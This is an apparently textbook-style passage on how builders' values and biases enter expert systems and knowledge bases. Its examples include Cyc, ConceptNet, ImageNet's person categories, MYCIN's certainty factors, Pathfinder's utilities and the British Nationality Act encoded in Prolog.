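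### Adam's criticism

The philosopher Alison Adam argued in *Artificial Knowing* (1998) that Cyc presented its builders' view of the world as everyone's. *Artificial Knowing Otherwise* (Keyes and Creel, 2022) describes one of her examples, a statement in Cyc that a driver in America is unlikely to get a speeding ticket for going less than 5 miles per hour over the limit. The builders labelled this knowledge rather than belief. Adam objected that a driver's race, gender, age and type of car also affect the risk. She thought Cyc's knowledge was that of middle-class professional men.

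Her later article *Deleting the subject* (2000) argues more generally that AI researchers assume the knower's identity doesn't matter, which hides a hierarchy that ranks the builders' perspective above those of less powerful groups, including women.

The speeding example is weaker than the general argument. Even if police ticket one group twice as often as another, a ticket at 3 miles per hour over the limit could be unlikely for both. The statement that a ticket is unlikely would then be true for both groups, but it would leave out a difference that matters a lot to some drivers.

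Lenat's list of things everybody knows might be a better example for Adam. It includes the claim that every animal has "a female mother and a male father". Some animals reproduce without a mate, and a child with two mothers may not consider a sperm donor a father. Lenat admits that many such statements are simplifications or misconceptions, but argues that what matters is whether people universally agree on them. Somebody still has to judge what people agree on, and according to Adam, Cyc's developers relied on their own understanding.

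Microtheories seem to offer a reply, because different groups' knowledge can go into different contexts. Lenat proposed describing each context partly by its culture, which could include sex, age, religion, ancestry and economic position. The infantry example makes explicit a hidden assumption that people are male, much as Adam would want.

Somebody could add an exception to the speeding rule by writing a narrower microtheory for drivers whom police stop unusually often, with a rule that they may well get a ticket. This would override the general rule only when the program had information that placed a driver in that group. The program would still treat the builders' experience as the normal case and the other drivers' experience as the exception, even if those drivers outnumbered the builders.

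The contexts also don't have equal standing. Lenat writes that most of Cyc's knowledge is "modally flat", meaning that the program treats it as true rather than as someone's belief. The builders could enter a view they rejected as the belief of a particular group, without having to label their own views this way. Adam noticed that they acknowledged this in the name "TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe". They deserve credit for that honesty, but a user who sees only the program's answers may never see the name.

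Microtheories therefore answer part of Adam's criticism, because they let builders record disagreements that one consistent set of facts would exclude. But they don't give anybody outside the project a say in which view becomes the default, which was her main concern. By contrast, a program she proposed to advise injured people on the law would show a woman past cases similar to hers and leave her to decide whether to go ahead, instead of predicting whether she would win.

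### Cyc today

Lenat worked on Cyc until his death in 2023. By then he and his team had entered 25 million rules, according to Knees (2026) in *Linas Labor*, a newspaper column on AI. Cycorp, the company he founded to develop the system, puts research spending in the first decade at $100 million. The company profile *Cycorp Company* describes Cycorp's main products as decision-support software for hospital operations and supply chains.

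This is a real business, but much narrower than Lenat's original aim. Cyc did not become the common-sense foundation from which other programs learn to read, and language models picked up much of their everyday knowledge from text without it. Knees nevertheless suggests that hand-written rules like Cyc's could help make today's models more accurate.

### Measuring stereotypes in common-sense collections

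If Cyc's problem was that its builders were too alike, inviting the public to contribute may not solve it. ConceptNet, a widely used collection of common-sense facts, grew out of a project that gathered statements from volunteers online. It stores facts as pairs of terms joined by a labelled link, and one of these links connects "lawyer" to "dishonest".

Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, measured how common such statements were in ConceptNet and in GenericsKB, a collection of general sentences from websites. They chose 329 words for groups of people, covering origin, gender, religion and profession. They turned ConceptNet's links into sentences and hid the name of the group, so that prejudice in the measuring programs would not affect the results. One program then rated the sentiment of each sentence as positive, negative or neutral, and another used the same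 scale to rate its regard, meaning how favourably it presents the group.

For each group *t*, the negative score is

100 × (negative statements about *t*) / (all statements about *t*),

and the positive score works the same way. The table gives the overall share of statements that were either positive or negative, since Mehrabi and colleagues count unearned praise as a harm too. It also shows how often the programs' ratings matched those of human raters.

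| Collection | Statements | Not neutral (sentiment) | Not neutral (regard) | Match with people (sentiment, regard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | Over 100,000 | 4.5% | 3.4% | 83%, 75% |
| GenericsKB | About 30,000 | 36.5% | 38.6% | 70%, 61% |

These percentages are unreliable estimates of how many statements are harmful. When the regard program rated a ConceptNet statement as negative, human raters agreed only about a third of the time. The program also missed about 30 percent of the statements that people considered prejudiced. The raters often disagreed with one another as well, with a kappa of only 0.38 for ConceptNet. A negative statement can also be fair, such as "prisoners have lost their freedom," which isn't a stereotype.

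The study is better evidence that the collections represent groups unequally. Some groups had no statements about them, while others had thousands. In ConceptNet, 17 percent of the statements about one group expressed negative regard, several times the overall rate, so opening the work to the public clearly did not keep prejudice out.

Mehrabi and colleagues then tested COMeT, a language model that other researchers had trained on ConceptNet to produce new common-sense statements. About a quarter of its statements about religious groups had negative regard, including one that Muslims cause terrorism. Some of this may have come from ordinary text rather than ConceptNet, because COMeT's makers started with a model already trained on such text.

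To see whether cleaning ConceptNet would help, the researchers removed every statement rated positive or negative and retrained COMeT. Human raters judged 60.5 percent of its output neutral, up from 55.8 percent. But the share they considered valid fell from 55.8 to 49.9 percent, presumably because the filter had removed true statements along with prejudiced ones. The small improvement also fits the suspicion that ConceptNet was not the only source of the prejudice.

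### From WordNet to ImageNet

WordNet, a twentieth-century database of English, groups nouns by meaning and arranges them in a hierarchy, in which a coffee table is a kind of table. ImageNet is a collection of 14 million labelled pictures that helped start the modern era of image recognition. Its builders took their categories from WordNet, searched the web for pictures of each noun, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that matched.

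WordNet's categories included 2,832 kinds of people, some of them slurs. A dictionary can include a slur to explain what it means, but in ImageNet the same entry became a label for photographs of particular people. ImageNet's team had tried to prevent this in 2009 by removing terms whose definitions described them as offensive or derogatory, but they missed terms that WordNet had not marked.

*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019; presented at a conference in 2020) describes an audit by a group that included members of the original team. The group asked 12 graduate students to go through the categories, and the students flagged 1,593 as unsafe, covering 600,040 pictures. The Art Newspaper (2019) reports that 438 of these categories were offensive in any context. The other 1,155 were sensitive, meaning that they could offend if applied wrongly. Yang and colleagues give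 classifying people by religion or sexual orientation as examples.

They also found that only 158 of the remaining 1,239 categories could be recognized in a picture. Nobody can tell from a photograph whether someone is a philanthropist, so workers who matched pictures to that word could only apply their own idea of what a philanthropist looks like. This makes the category a source of stereotypes when somebody has to illustrate it, even though it is harmless in a dictionary.

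The problem became widely known in 2019 through ImageNet Roulette, a website by the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford that applied these labels to people's photographs. The ImageNet team had already disabled downloads of the full collection that January, according to its notice *Towards Fairer Datasets*. In an update, ImageNet (2021) announced that it had removed 2,702 of the person categories, leaving 130.

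It is hard to say how much harm the categories did. Most research used a smaller set of 1,000 categories, which the removal did not affect. Only three of those are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The audit also depended on the judgement of 12 students from one university department. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that what counts as offensive is subjective and changes over time, and they planned to let website visitors report further categories.

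### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as a person and their occupation. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022) reviews 18 papers on social bias in these graphs. In Wikidata, a large graph that volunteers maintain, about 70 percent of the people listed are men and 20 percent are women, with no gender given for most of the rest.

Kraft and Usbeck point out that a graph can be accurate and still lead to unfair predictions. A list of American presidents that contains only men is correct, but a program that learns from it may treat being male as a qualification for the job. There are no factual errors to fix, so the builders have to decide whether the program should predict from the past at all.

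Bias can also enter when programs fill a graph automatically. Kraft and Usbeck describe a study of a program that extracted facts from Wikipedia. The program was better at recognising when men had spouses than when women did, although more of the women in the data had spouses recorded. Of the three remedies the researchers tried, only cutting the data to equal numbers of men and women reduced the bias without making the program worse.

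Some facts in a graph are disputed. Another researcher asked online contributors whether Catalonia is part of Spain and got widely differing answers. He recommended asking contributors for evidence and recording their backgrounds. This would partly address Adam's concern, because users could find out whose view a fact represents, but it would also mean collecting personal information from people who may have good reasons not to give it.

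*Leveraging Ontologies to Document Bias in Data* (Russo and Vidal, 2024) presents an ontology with 389 classes for describing biases in machine-learning data and how to measure them. This vocabulary gives teams a common way to report problems, but a team that relies on it may overlook biases that have no term in it. Russo and Vidal warn that a standard vocabulary could discourage people from thinking critically and recommend that users add terms from their own investigations.

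## Numbers in the rules and the trade-offs they hide

Once builders have terms for diseases and drugs, they often have to decide how strongly one fact supports another, usually by choosing a number. MYCIN's experts rated each of their rules from 1 to 10, which gave the rule its certainty factor. That number can include the expert's opinion about which mistake would be worse, even though it looks like a fact about bacteria. A doctor who reads the rule can't tell how much of the number is opinion.

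### How certainty factors combine

Suppose two MYCIN rules support the same conclusion with certainty factors *x* and *y*. The inference engine combines them as

*x* + *y*(1 − *x*).

With 0.6 and 0.5, this gives 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first rule removes 60 percent of the doubt, and the second removes half of what is left. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total never passes 1.

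This formula has a meaning in ordinary probability, which Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992) explain in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*. Let λ be how many times likelier the evidence is when the conclusion is true than when it is false. For supporting evidence, the certainty factor corresponds to

1 − 1/λ.

A factor of 0.6 therefore represents evidence that is 2.5 times as likely if the conclusion is true as if it is false, and a factor of 0.5 means the evidence is twice as likely. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, these ratios multiply, so together the evidence is five times as likely and the combined factor is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

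On this interpretation, a certainty factor of 0.8 multiplies the odds of a disease by five. The resulting chance depends on how common the disease was to begin with, so a factor of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80 percent chance.

| Chance before the evidence | Chance after evidence worth 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 83% |
| 1 in 10 | 36% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |

MYCIN had no separate number for how likely an infection was before any evidence was considered. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz (1991), in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, point out that the program in effect treated all infections as equally common when it chose a treatment, though some diseases are many orders of magnitude more common than others. The experts may have partly corrected for this by giving lower numbers to rare infections. If so, their numbers already combined the strength of the evidence with how common the infection was,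 before any question of values came up.

The formula also counts related evidence as if it were independent. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives one rule in which a low white-cell count supports *E. coli* at 0.75 and another in which steroid treatment supports it at 0.4. If both applied to the same patient, the total would be 0.85. But Clancey explains both rules by the patient's weak defences, which allow bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body to cause an infection. Once the blood count has shown this weakness, the steroid treatment may add very little evidence.

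MYCIN's rules also required experts to judge how strongly a symptom suggests a disease. Heckerman and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people find it easier to judge how often a disease causes a symptom. With a program based on probability, experts can give the easier estimate and the program can calculate the other.

### How bad a missed case would be

Clancey studied MYCIN's rules closely because he wanted to use them to teach medical students. He concluded that the certainty factors in rules about the causes of disease were generally "a mixture of probabilistic and cost/benefit judgment". An expert's number reflected both how strongly the evidence pointed to an organism and how important it was to consider that organism when choosing a treatment.

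In an invented example, the evidence supports two bacteria equally, and an honest rating for each would be 0.2. One causes a mild illness and the other can kill within a day. The program treats anything that scores at least 0.3, so the expert gives the deadly one 0.4 to make sure it gets treated.

The result is sensible for this patient, but a doctor who reads the printout will think the deadly infection is better supported than the mild one, and might stop looking for other explanations. An engineer might later compare the rule with hospital records, find that 0.4 is too high, and correct it to 0.2. The correction would make the number more accurate but leave patients with the deadly infection untreated. MYCIN also had a separate policy of covering some less likely organisms, so it could count the same danger twice.

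A team can find out which numbers deserve this much attention by changing them and rerunning cases, which is called sensitivity analysis. Henrion and colleagues recommend asking whether a change within the plausible range would alter the decision. In the example, lowering 0.4 to 0.35 doesn't change the decision, but lowering it to 0.25 does. They argue that approximate numbers are often good enough. This makes small errors less worrying, but it doesn't help separate the evidence from the expert's fear of missing a case.

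The engineer could instead store the two judgements separately, as a probability and a utility (a number for how good or bad an outcome is). The engineer could then correct the probability from hospital records without changing the judgement about danger.

### Tetracycline and young children

MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children contains no certainty factor, but it hides a trade-off in the same way. The rule applies to patients under eight in Clancey's 1983 article and to those under seven in his 1993 recollection, so a seven-year-old could get the drug only under the later account.

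The rule puzzled Clancey early on, so he wrote an essay about it in 1975, and by 1983 he could explain the reasoning behind it. The drug binds to growing bone, which stains the teeth. This is an undesirable change to the body, so the doctor should not give the drug. MYCIN contained none of these steps. Clancey didn't think the experts had deliberately removed them, since doctors often couldn't say why a rule they followed was correct. The reasons are the same for every patient, so doctors don't need to go through them each time.

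The value judgement comes in the last step. Clancey's list of undesirable changes includes nausea and diarrhoea, yet doctors prescribe plenty of drugs that cause them. He rightly observes that people feel no need to ask why nobody wants black teeth, but the rule also depends on what people would accept to avoid black teeth.

In *Using Decision Theory to Justify Heuristics*, Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1986) proposed checking rules of this kind by treating them as decisions under uncertainty. They illustrated the method with a rule from MYCIN, Shortliffe's own program. The method requires an engineer to state what could happen if a doctor does or does not follow the rule, and how likely and how bad each outcome would be.

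For tetracycline, suppose that the drug raises the chance of a cure by *r* compared with the best alternative, and stains the child's teeth with probability *s*. Let *L* be the loss from an uncured infection and *C* the loss from stained teeth. Giving the drug avoids an expected loss of *rL* and adds an expected loss of *sC*. Avoiding it is right when *sC* is larger than *rL*, that is, when

*C*/*L* > *r*/*s*.

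For example, if *r* = 0.02 and *s* = 0.3, then *r*/*s* is about 0.07, so a doctor should avoid the drug if staining is more than about 7 percent as bad as an uncured infection. These values of *r* and *s* are invented, not medical estimates.

If an uncured infection means another week of mild fever, a 7 percent chance of one averages out to about half a day of fever. Nearly every parent would accept that to protect a child's permanent teeth, so the rule is right. If an uncured infection means death, the rule is right only if stained teeth are worse than a 7 percent chance of the child dying. Hardly any parent would agree, so the child should get the drug.

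The answer also depends on how much tetracycline improves the chance of a cure compared with the alternatives. The next table changes only this improvement and keeps *s* at 0.3.

| Invented situation | *r* | Avoid tetracycline if staining is worse than |
|---|---|---|
| Another drug works almost as well | 0.02 | 7% of the loss from an uncured infection |
| Other drugs work noticeably less well | 0.10 | 33% |
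| Other drugs work much less well | 0.30 | 100% |
| Nothing else is likely to work | 0.60 | 200% |

In the last row, a doctor should withhold the drug only if stained teeth are twice as bad as the infection. The rule as MYCIN's team wrote it gives the same answer in every row.

This may have done little harm in practice. In one of MYCIN's rules for choosing drugs, which Shortliffe reproduces, tetracycline ranks fourth of five for the bacterium bacteroides, with a score of 0.28, while the top two drugs score 0.99. A child who can take either of those loses nothing by avoiding tetracycline. A simple rule is also quicker to use than a calculation, and a doctor treating a sick child may not want to estimate four quantities. The decision analysis can support the simple rule by showing that it gives the right answer for nearly all the patients the program will be used for, and can identify the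 exceptions the engineer should write in.

The age limit is a simplification too. If the risk of staining falls as the teeth finish forming, *s* gets smaller and the case for avoiding the drug weakens gradually, so there need not be a sudden change at age seven or eight. With *r* still at 0.02, lowering *s* from 0.3 to 0.05 raises the threshold from 7 to 40 percent.

Even when the calculation is open, someone has to choose whose losses it uses. The parents would normally decide, but the child will live with the teeth and may care about them more at sixteen than the parents do now.

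### Preferences in the order of a list

A rule can contain a preference without containing a number. By 1996, CARE, a rule language from the Regenstrief Institute in Indiana, had been producing reminders for doctors for more than 20 years. *Representing CARE Rules in a Decision-theoretic Formalism* (Wagner, Overhage and colleagues, 1996) examined 21 CARE rules, which contained 184 reminders. Each rule sent only the first reminder whose conditions the patient met.

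A rule for uncontrolled high blood pressure listed reminders to increase ACE inhibitors first, then calcium-channel blockers, then beta-blockers. This order reflected the knowledge engineer's preference, based on the medical literature. A doctor who received the reminder would see only the recommended drug. If opinion about the drugs changed, somebody would have to notice that the order mattered and rearrange the list.

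Builders of reminder systems also had a rule of thumb that no more than 66 percent of a rule's reminders should be false alarms. That limit allows about two unnecessary interruptions for each useful one, whether the reminder concerns a routine test or a dangerous allergy. Wagner and colleagues wanted the program to weigh each reminder separately. Their model distinguishes four outcomes, depending on whether the reminder is appropriate and whether the doctor follows it. Ignoring a bad reminder wastes a little of the doctor's time, but following it could mean giving penicillin to an allergic patient.

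They showed that this model could represent every rule in their sample, using a utility for each drug instead of the fixed order. They had not yet collected the probabilities and utilities or built the system, so the study doesn't show that patients would do better. They cited Langlotz's argument that decision theory divides a hard choice into simpler questions, such as how reliable the records are and how likely the doctor is to ignore the reminder. They suspected that doctors could answer these questions more accurately, but did not test this.

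### Pathfinder and its expert

Pathfinder made both kinds of number explicit. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began it in 1983 to help pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases from tissue under a microscope. It covers more than 60 diseases, including mononucleosis, which is usually harmless, and Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that can look similar. General pathologists find this work difficult. In one large study that Heckerman and colleagues cite, specialists had to change up to 65 percent of the diagnoses for certain diseases.

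The first version used rules without any measure of uncertainty, and the team soon abandoned it. The second combined evidence using Dempster–Shafer theory. The researchers then switched the program to ordinary probability without telling their expert, Bharat Nathwani, who exclaimed after a few cases that its accuracy had improved significantly. A later formal comparison also found that ordinary probability matched the expert's judgments better than certainty factors did.

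Before Nathwani could give probabilities, the team had to define what he was estimating. One specialist called a certain type of cell "rare" if a section of tissue contained one to five, while another allowed up to ten. Four specialists argued over such terms, and Nathwani decided when they couldn't agree. He then spent about 39 hours supplying 13,736 probabilities for the later version of the program.

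Setting the utilities took about 60 hours. The team needed a number for each of about 3,600 combinations of the disease a patient has and the disease a pathologist diagnoses. Nathwani reduced this to 1,296 by grouping diseases with the same treatment and outlook. The researchers avoided most of the remaining questions by dividing outcomes into parts, such as the harm from delaying a treatment and the harm from having it unnecessarily.

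They believed that these numbers should reflect the patient's preferences, but they asked Nathwani because he knew the consequences of the various mistakes. Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, admit that his first answers differed from a typical patient's. Specialists like to distinguish diseases that have identical treatments because this helps research. They also worry about embarrassment and lawsuits. To remove these biases, Nathwani imagined that he had each disease himself.

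The questions had to cover everything from a course of antibiotics to death on one scale. The team did this in three steps:

1. They asked Nathwani how much he would pay to avoid various small risks of death. His answers implied about $20 for each one-in-a-million chance, a unit called a micromort.
2. For minor outcomes, they asked how much he would pay to avoid them. If he would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics, that outcome was as bad as 5 micromorts.
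3. For major outcomes, he imagined a pill that would either cure him or kill him painlessly. The highest risk of death he would accept from the pill measured how bad the outcome was.

Another patient could answer very differently. Suppose a pathologist thinks a patient has a 90 percent chance of mononucleosis and a 10 percent chance of Hodgkin's disease. Waiting could let a cancer spread, but treatment is likely to make the patient sterile and raises the risk of other cancers. The losses in this table are invented. They measure, in micromorts, how much worse each mistake is than a correct diagnosis.

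| Patient | Loss from missing Hodgkin's | Loss from unnecessary treatment | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from treating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has grown-up children | 200,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 9,000 | Treat |
| Hopes to have children | 200,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 36,000 | Wait |

Both patients have the same tissue and the same probabilities, but a program that used only one set of utilities would be wrong for one of them. If a program printed only a diagnosis, neither patient would have any reason to object.

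Heckerman and colleagues saw this problem in Pathfinder. Its recommended diagnoses could change significantly when they entered another patient's utilities, and questioning every patient would have taken too long. So they stopped the program from recommending diagnoses. It displayed the probability of each disease and suggested what to look for next.

Those suggestions still used Nathwani's utilities, but the team found in an informal check that the utilities barely affected them. The suggestions were often similar when the team substituted a crude scale that counted only confusions between harmless and malignant diseases and treated a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm. Pathfinder was much more sensitive to changes in its probabilities, and even minor ones could sharply reduce its performance.

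### What the evaluation found

Heckerman and Nathwani compared two versions of Pathfinder on 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. Pathfinder 1 assumed that, for any given disease, seeing one feature in the tissue made no other feature more or less likely. Pathfinder 2 represented the connections between features. A pathologist who did not specialize in lymph nodes examined the tissue and entered what she saw.

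Nathwani rated the probabilities from each version out of 10 without knowing which version had produced them. He also gave his own probabilities for each case, using the same list of features, so that the researchers could measure how much the differences mattered to patients. They calculated the best diagnosis from his probabilities and from the program's, then used his probabilities and utilities to work out how much worse the program's choice was for the patient.

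| Measure | Pathfinder 1 | Pathfinder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nathwani's average rating | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Same best diagnosis as Nathwani's | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average loss to the patient | 340 micromorts | 16 micromorts |

At $20 per micromort, the one-point improvement in ratings was worth about $6,000 per case, so the roughly 40 extra hours of work on Pathfinder 2 would pay for themselves after three cases. This is a good argument for stating utilities, because no one could have judged from the ratings alone whether the work was worthwhile.

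However, the dollar figure comes from a handful of cases in which the program and Nathwani disagreed, and the researchers put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at 8 percent. The figure also depends on Nathwani's preferences. At $2 per micromort, the same improvement would be worth about $650.

Heckerman and Nathwani also conclude that Pathfinder 2 was at least as accurate as its expert. The evaluation can't really support this, because Nathwani's judgement was the standard of accuracy, so he scored perfectly by definition. They didn't use the patient's true disease as the standard because the non-specialist misread some features, and those errors would have hidden the difference between the two versions. The result shows that the program could reproduce Nathwani's conclusions from a list of features. If he was wrong about a disease, a program that agreed with him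 would still have scored well.

An earlier evaluation of Pathfinder 1 had exposed one such error. Nathwani had said that a certain type of cell cluster never appeared in most of the diseases. While testing the program, he saw small numbers of these clusters where he hadn't expected them. He spent the next year watching for them in his daily work and then gave better-informed probabilities. He could make this kind of correction because the program stored his belief about the clusters as a separate number.

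### Who should weigh the mistakes

Pathfinder's designers saw the pathologist as someone who provides information and leaves the patient to decide which risks to take. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, argues that experts can't avoid weighing the consequences of error themselves. She is writing about scientists who advise the public, but her argument applies equally to an expert who supplies numbers for a program.

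Evidence always leaves some uncertainty, so an expert has to decide which doubts are small enough to ignore. Other people will act on what the expert tells them, and experts have the same duty as everyone else to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions. Douglas compares an expert to somebody who thinks a building may be on fire. Shouting "Fire!" too readily can get people hurt in the rush to escape, and waiting for certainty can leave them to burn. Anyone who considered the evidence for a fire but neither danger would be reckless.

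Douglas argues that experts may use their values to decide how much an uncertainty matters, but not as a substitute for evidence. A doctor can reasonably warn of meningitis on weaker evidence than they would need for a cold, but can't report meningitis because the hospital wants to fill a research trial. She also argues that most people know little about a discipline's internal standards and trust experts because following their advice tends to work, not because experts keep values out of their work.

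One objection is that this weighing belongs to the patient, or to the public when a decision affects many people. Nathwani knew far more than his patients about lymph nodes, but not about how much they wanted children. Nobody chose him to make that decision for them. Cooke's test questions could show whether Nathwani's probabilities were reliable, but there are no correct answers for checking his utilities. On this view, experts should report only how likely each outcome is, as Pathfinder did.

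This seems right for large trade-offs that patients can understand, like infertility or stained teeth. It works less well for the many small judgements that go into the probabilities. Douglas points out that experts can't make all their uncertainties visible to the public, and Nathwani's cell clusters are a good example. If an expert enters a probability of zero for a feature in some disease, seeing that feature rules out the disease whatever else the pathologist finds, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. Entering one in a thousand keeps the disease possible. An expert who has never seen the combination could defend either number, but the choice matters much more if the disease is a treatable cancer. A patient who sees only the final probabilities can't weigh that risk, so the expert has to.

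Some trade-offs also can't be left to individual patients because the result affects everyone. If a hospital lets its reminder system send more false alarms, doctors may start to ignore useful alarms, including those about other patients. To set the limit, the hospital could ask a group of patients and doctors how many interruptions they would accept for each serious error prevented, and record their answer beside the number in the rule.

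## Using laws and past decisions as the source of rules

Experts are hard to interview and often disagree, so some builders have taken their rules from laws or records of past decisions instead. A legislature has already settled a law's wording, and a builder can adjust a program until it reproduces past decisions. Builders still have to judge what the rules should be, even though both sources appear to spare them this. Encoding a law means choosing how to read it, and a program that copies past decisions also copies whatever was wrong with them.

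### The British Nationality Act as a program

In the summer of 1983, Fariba Sadri, a student in a research group at Imperial College London, spent two months translating most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic without help from a lawyer. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the result. The Act had just introduced several new classes of citizenship and was controversial. It also suited the experiment because it was fairly self-contained and no court rulings had yet complicated it.

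The group used Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists largely of if-then rules. Under section 1(1) of the Act, a child born in the UK after the Act took effect is British if either parent is a British citizen or settled there, which roughly means living there with no time limit on their stay. In plain logic, that becomes

becomesCitizen(*x*, *d*) ← bornInUK(*x*, *d*) ∧ *d* ≥ 1 January 1983 ∧ parent(*z*, *x*) ∧ (isCitizen(*z*, *d*) ∨ isSettled(*z*, *d*)).

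The arrow means "if", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Here *x* is the child, *d* is the date of birth, and *z* is any parent of the child.

Like MYCIN, the program works backward from a question. In the group's example, the user asks whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. Peter was born in the UK in May 1983, so the answer depends on his parents, and the program prints a question about his father, William. William was born in 1952, long before the Act, so other rules determine his citizenship. The user confirms that William held the older status of citizen of the UK and Colonies and had the right to live in the UK. The program concludes that Peter is British under section 1(1), and if the user types "how", it prints the rules it used to reach that conclusion.

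About 150 rules ran on a small computer of the time, and Sadri and her colleagues estimated that the complete Act would need about 500. They wrote that the problem of eliciting knowledge was "almost entirely absent" because the law was already on paper. They didn't need interviews to get the rules, but they still had to decide questions that the text left open.

For example, section 1(2) presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the UK was born there to a qualifying parent, unless someone shows otherwise. A simple translation into Prolog would reverse this presumption, because Prolog normally makes the closed-world assumption. If nobody knew who the parents were, the program couldn't prove that either of them qualified, so it would conclude that neither did and refuse citizenship to the babies Parliament wanted to protect. The group avoided this by having the program ask about the parents'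 status only after someone has identified both of them.

They also had to decide when such a baby becomes a citizen. They thought the Act implied the moment of birth, but that may be unknown, so they used the date the baby was found. If the parents turn up later and neither qualifies, the program would have to withdraw the child's citizenship. The group found nothing in the Act about this and suspected that its drafters had not thought of it.

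The program assumes that vague conditions, such as "good character" or "sufficient knowledge of English", are met and includes them in its answer, for example "this person is a citizen if they are of good character". This leaves the value judgement to an official, as the Act does. This is sensible for a research program, but less useful to an applicant who wants to know whether an old conviction counts against them.

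Later sections of the Act kept changing the meaning of earlier ones. For example, Section 47 allows a child to become legitimate when the parents marry, which can change who legally counts as a parent. The group therefore had to attach a date to parenthood and revise every rule that mentioned it. They saw no alternative to trial and error. They also found that whether a change was easy depended largely on luck.

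### Leith's objection

Philip Leith was writing a doctoral thesis on legal expert systems when the Imperial College group became prominent, and in the 1980s he published a fierce attack on the group's approach. He restates it in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith, 2010), arguing that people have to interpret legislation in a social context, and that a set of if-then rules leaves this context out while appearing to contain the law.

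Suppose a foreign mother has lived in Britain for six years, spends ten months abroad nursing her father, and returns a week before giving birth. Whether her baby is British may depend on whether she still counted as resident while she was away. The program can only refer that question to the user, who must decide what residence means before the program can apply its rules.

Sergot and colleagues accepted part of this in advance, writing that they were not trying to simulate legal reasoning, only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases. So the disagreement is partly about how many cases depend on a contested word. Peter's case doesn't, and his family might be glad of a program that took them through 500 interlocking rules. A correct checklist can be useful when the law is this complicated, though Leith dismisses most supposedly working legal expert systems as little better than checklists.

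Leith blames lawyers as well as programmers. Many British lawyers of the time had learned a simple view of law as a body of rules, which he associates with the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, so expert systems seemed natural to them. His account comes from one side of a bitter dispute. He admits his original paper could have been more measured, and reports that Sergot later described it as wrong on most or all counts.

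Researchers who encode laws have since moved some way towards Leith's view. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, report that early coders thought they could translate law into code literally, but current researchers question this and look for better ways to interpret the text. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, likewise treat turning legal text into rules as implicitly including an explanation of the text. If they are right, a reviewer needs to see that explanation as well as the rules.

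### Unmarried fathers

A program that encodes a law faithfully can still be unfair if the law is unfair. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum made this point about the nationality program. Section 50 of the Act counted a woman as the mother of all her children, but a man as the father of only his legitimate ones. The table shows how this affected a child born in the UK to one British parent and one who was neither British nor settled there.

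| Parents | British parent | Is the child British under section 1(1)? |
|---|---|---|
| Married | Mother | Yes |
| Married | Father | Yes |
| Unmarried | Mother | Yes |
| Unmarried | Father | No |

Sergot and colleagues treated section 50 as a technical detail that required only a minor adjustment to the rules, but it decided the nationality of a child in the last row. Parliament later changed the law for children born from July 2006.

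Friedman and Nissenbaum call a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They divide bias by where it comes from:

- Preexisting bias comes from society, institutions or the builders' own attitudes, and exists before anyone builds the system. The rule about unmarried fathers is an example.
- Technical bias comes from the limits of computers, or from forcing human ideas into a form that a computer can handle. The simple translation of the section on abandoned babies would have belonged here.
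- Emergent bias appears once people use the system, often because the users or the world differ from what the builders expected.

"Bias in Computer Systems" argues that the nationality program was also at risk of emergent bias. Its builders knew the law well, but an adviser in a developing country might not be able to answer some of its questions or know about other legal routes to citizenship. The program also could not take in later court decisions, so it could keep giving advice that those decisions had made wrong.

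The categories help a team decide whom to go to with a problem. An engineer can fix a technical bias without help. But an engineer who quietly counted unmarried fathers as parents would have led families to believe their children were British when officials would refuse them passports. It would be better to encode the law accurately and print a note that the answer depends on whether the parents are married. The family could then get advice, and anyone who objected to the law would know which section to challenge.

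### Three coders and one Copyright Act

If encoding a law involved no judgement, different people would write much the same rules. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) tested this with three legally trained research assistants who had already worked together on a coding project. In the first week, each separately encoded four sections of the Australian Copyright Act, which allow fair use of a work for purposes such as research, criticism, parody and news. In the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on key terms, then encoded three other sections.

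The researchers compared the coders in pairs. They divided the number of terms two coders shared by the average number the two had used, then did the same for rules. If one coder used 60 terms and another 40, and they shared 5, the similarity would be 5/50, or 10 percent. The researchers repeated the comparison after standardizing differences in style, such as capital letters and verb tenses.

| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2, after the meeting |
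|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4% | 58% |
| Terms, tidied | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1% |
| Rules, tidied | 17% | 39% |

The zero overstates the coders' disagreement. "If A or B, then C" gives the same answers as two separate rules, "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", but a comparison of the text treats them as different. The study measured how similar the rules looked, not how often they gave the same answer about a real dispute. It also had only three coders, who worked on different sections each week, so the improvement can't be attributed to the meeting alone. Still, in the second week the coders shared most of their terms but wrote mostly different rules with them.

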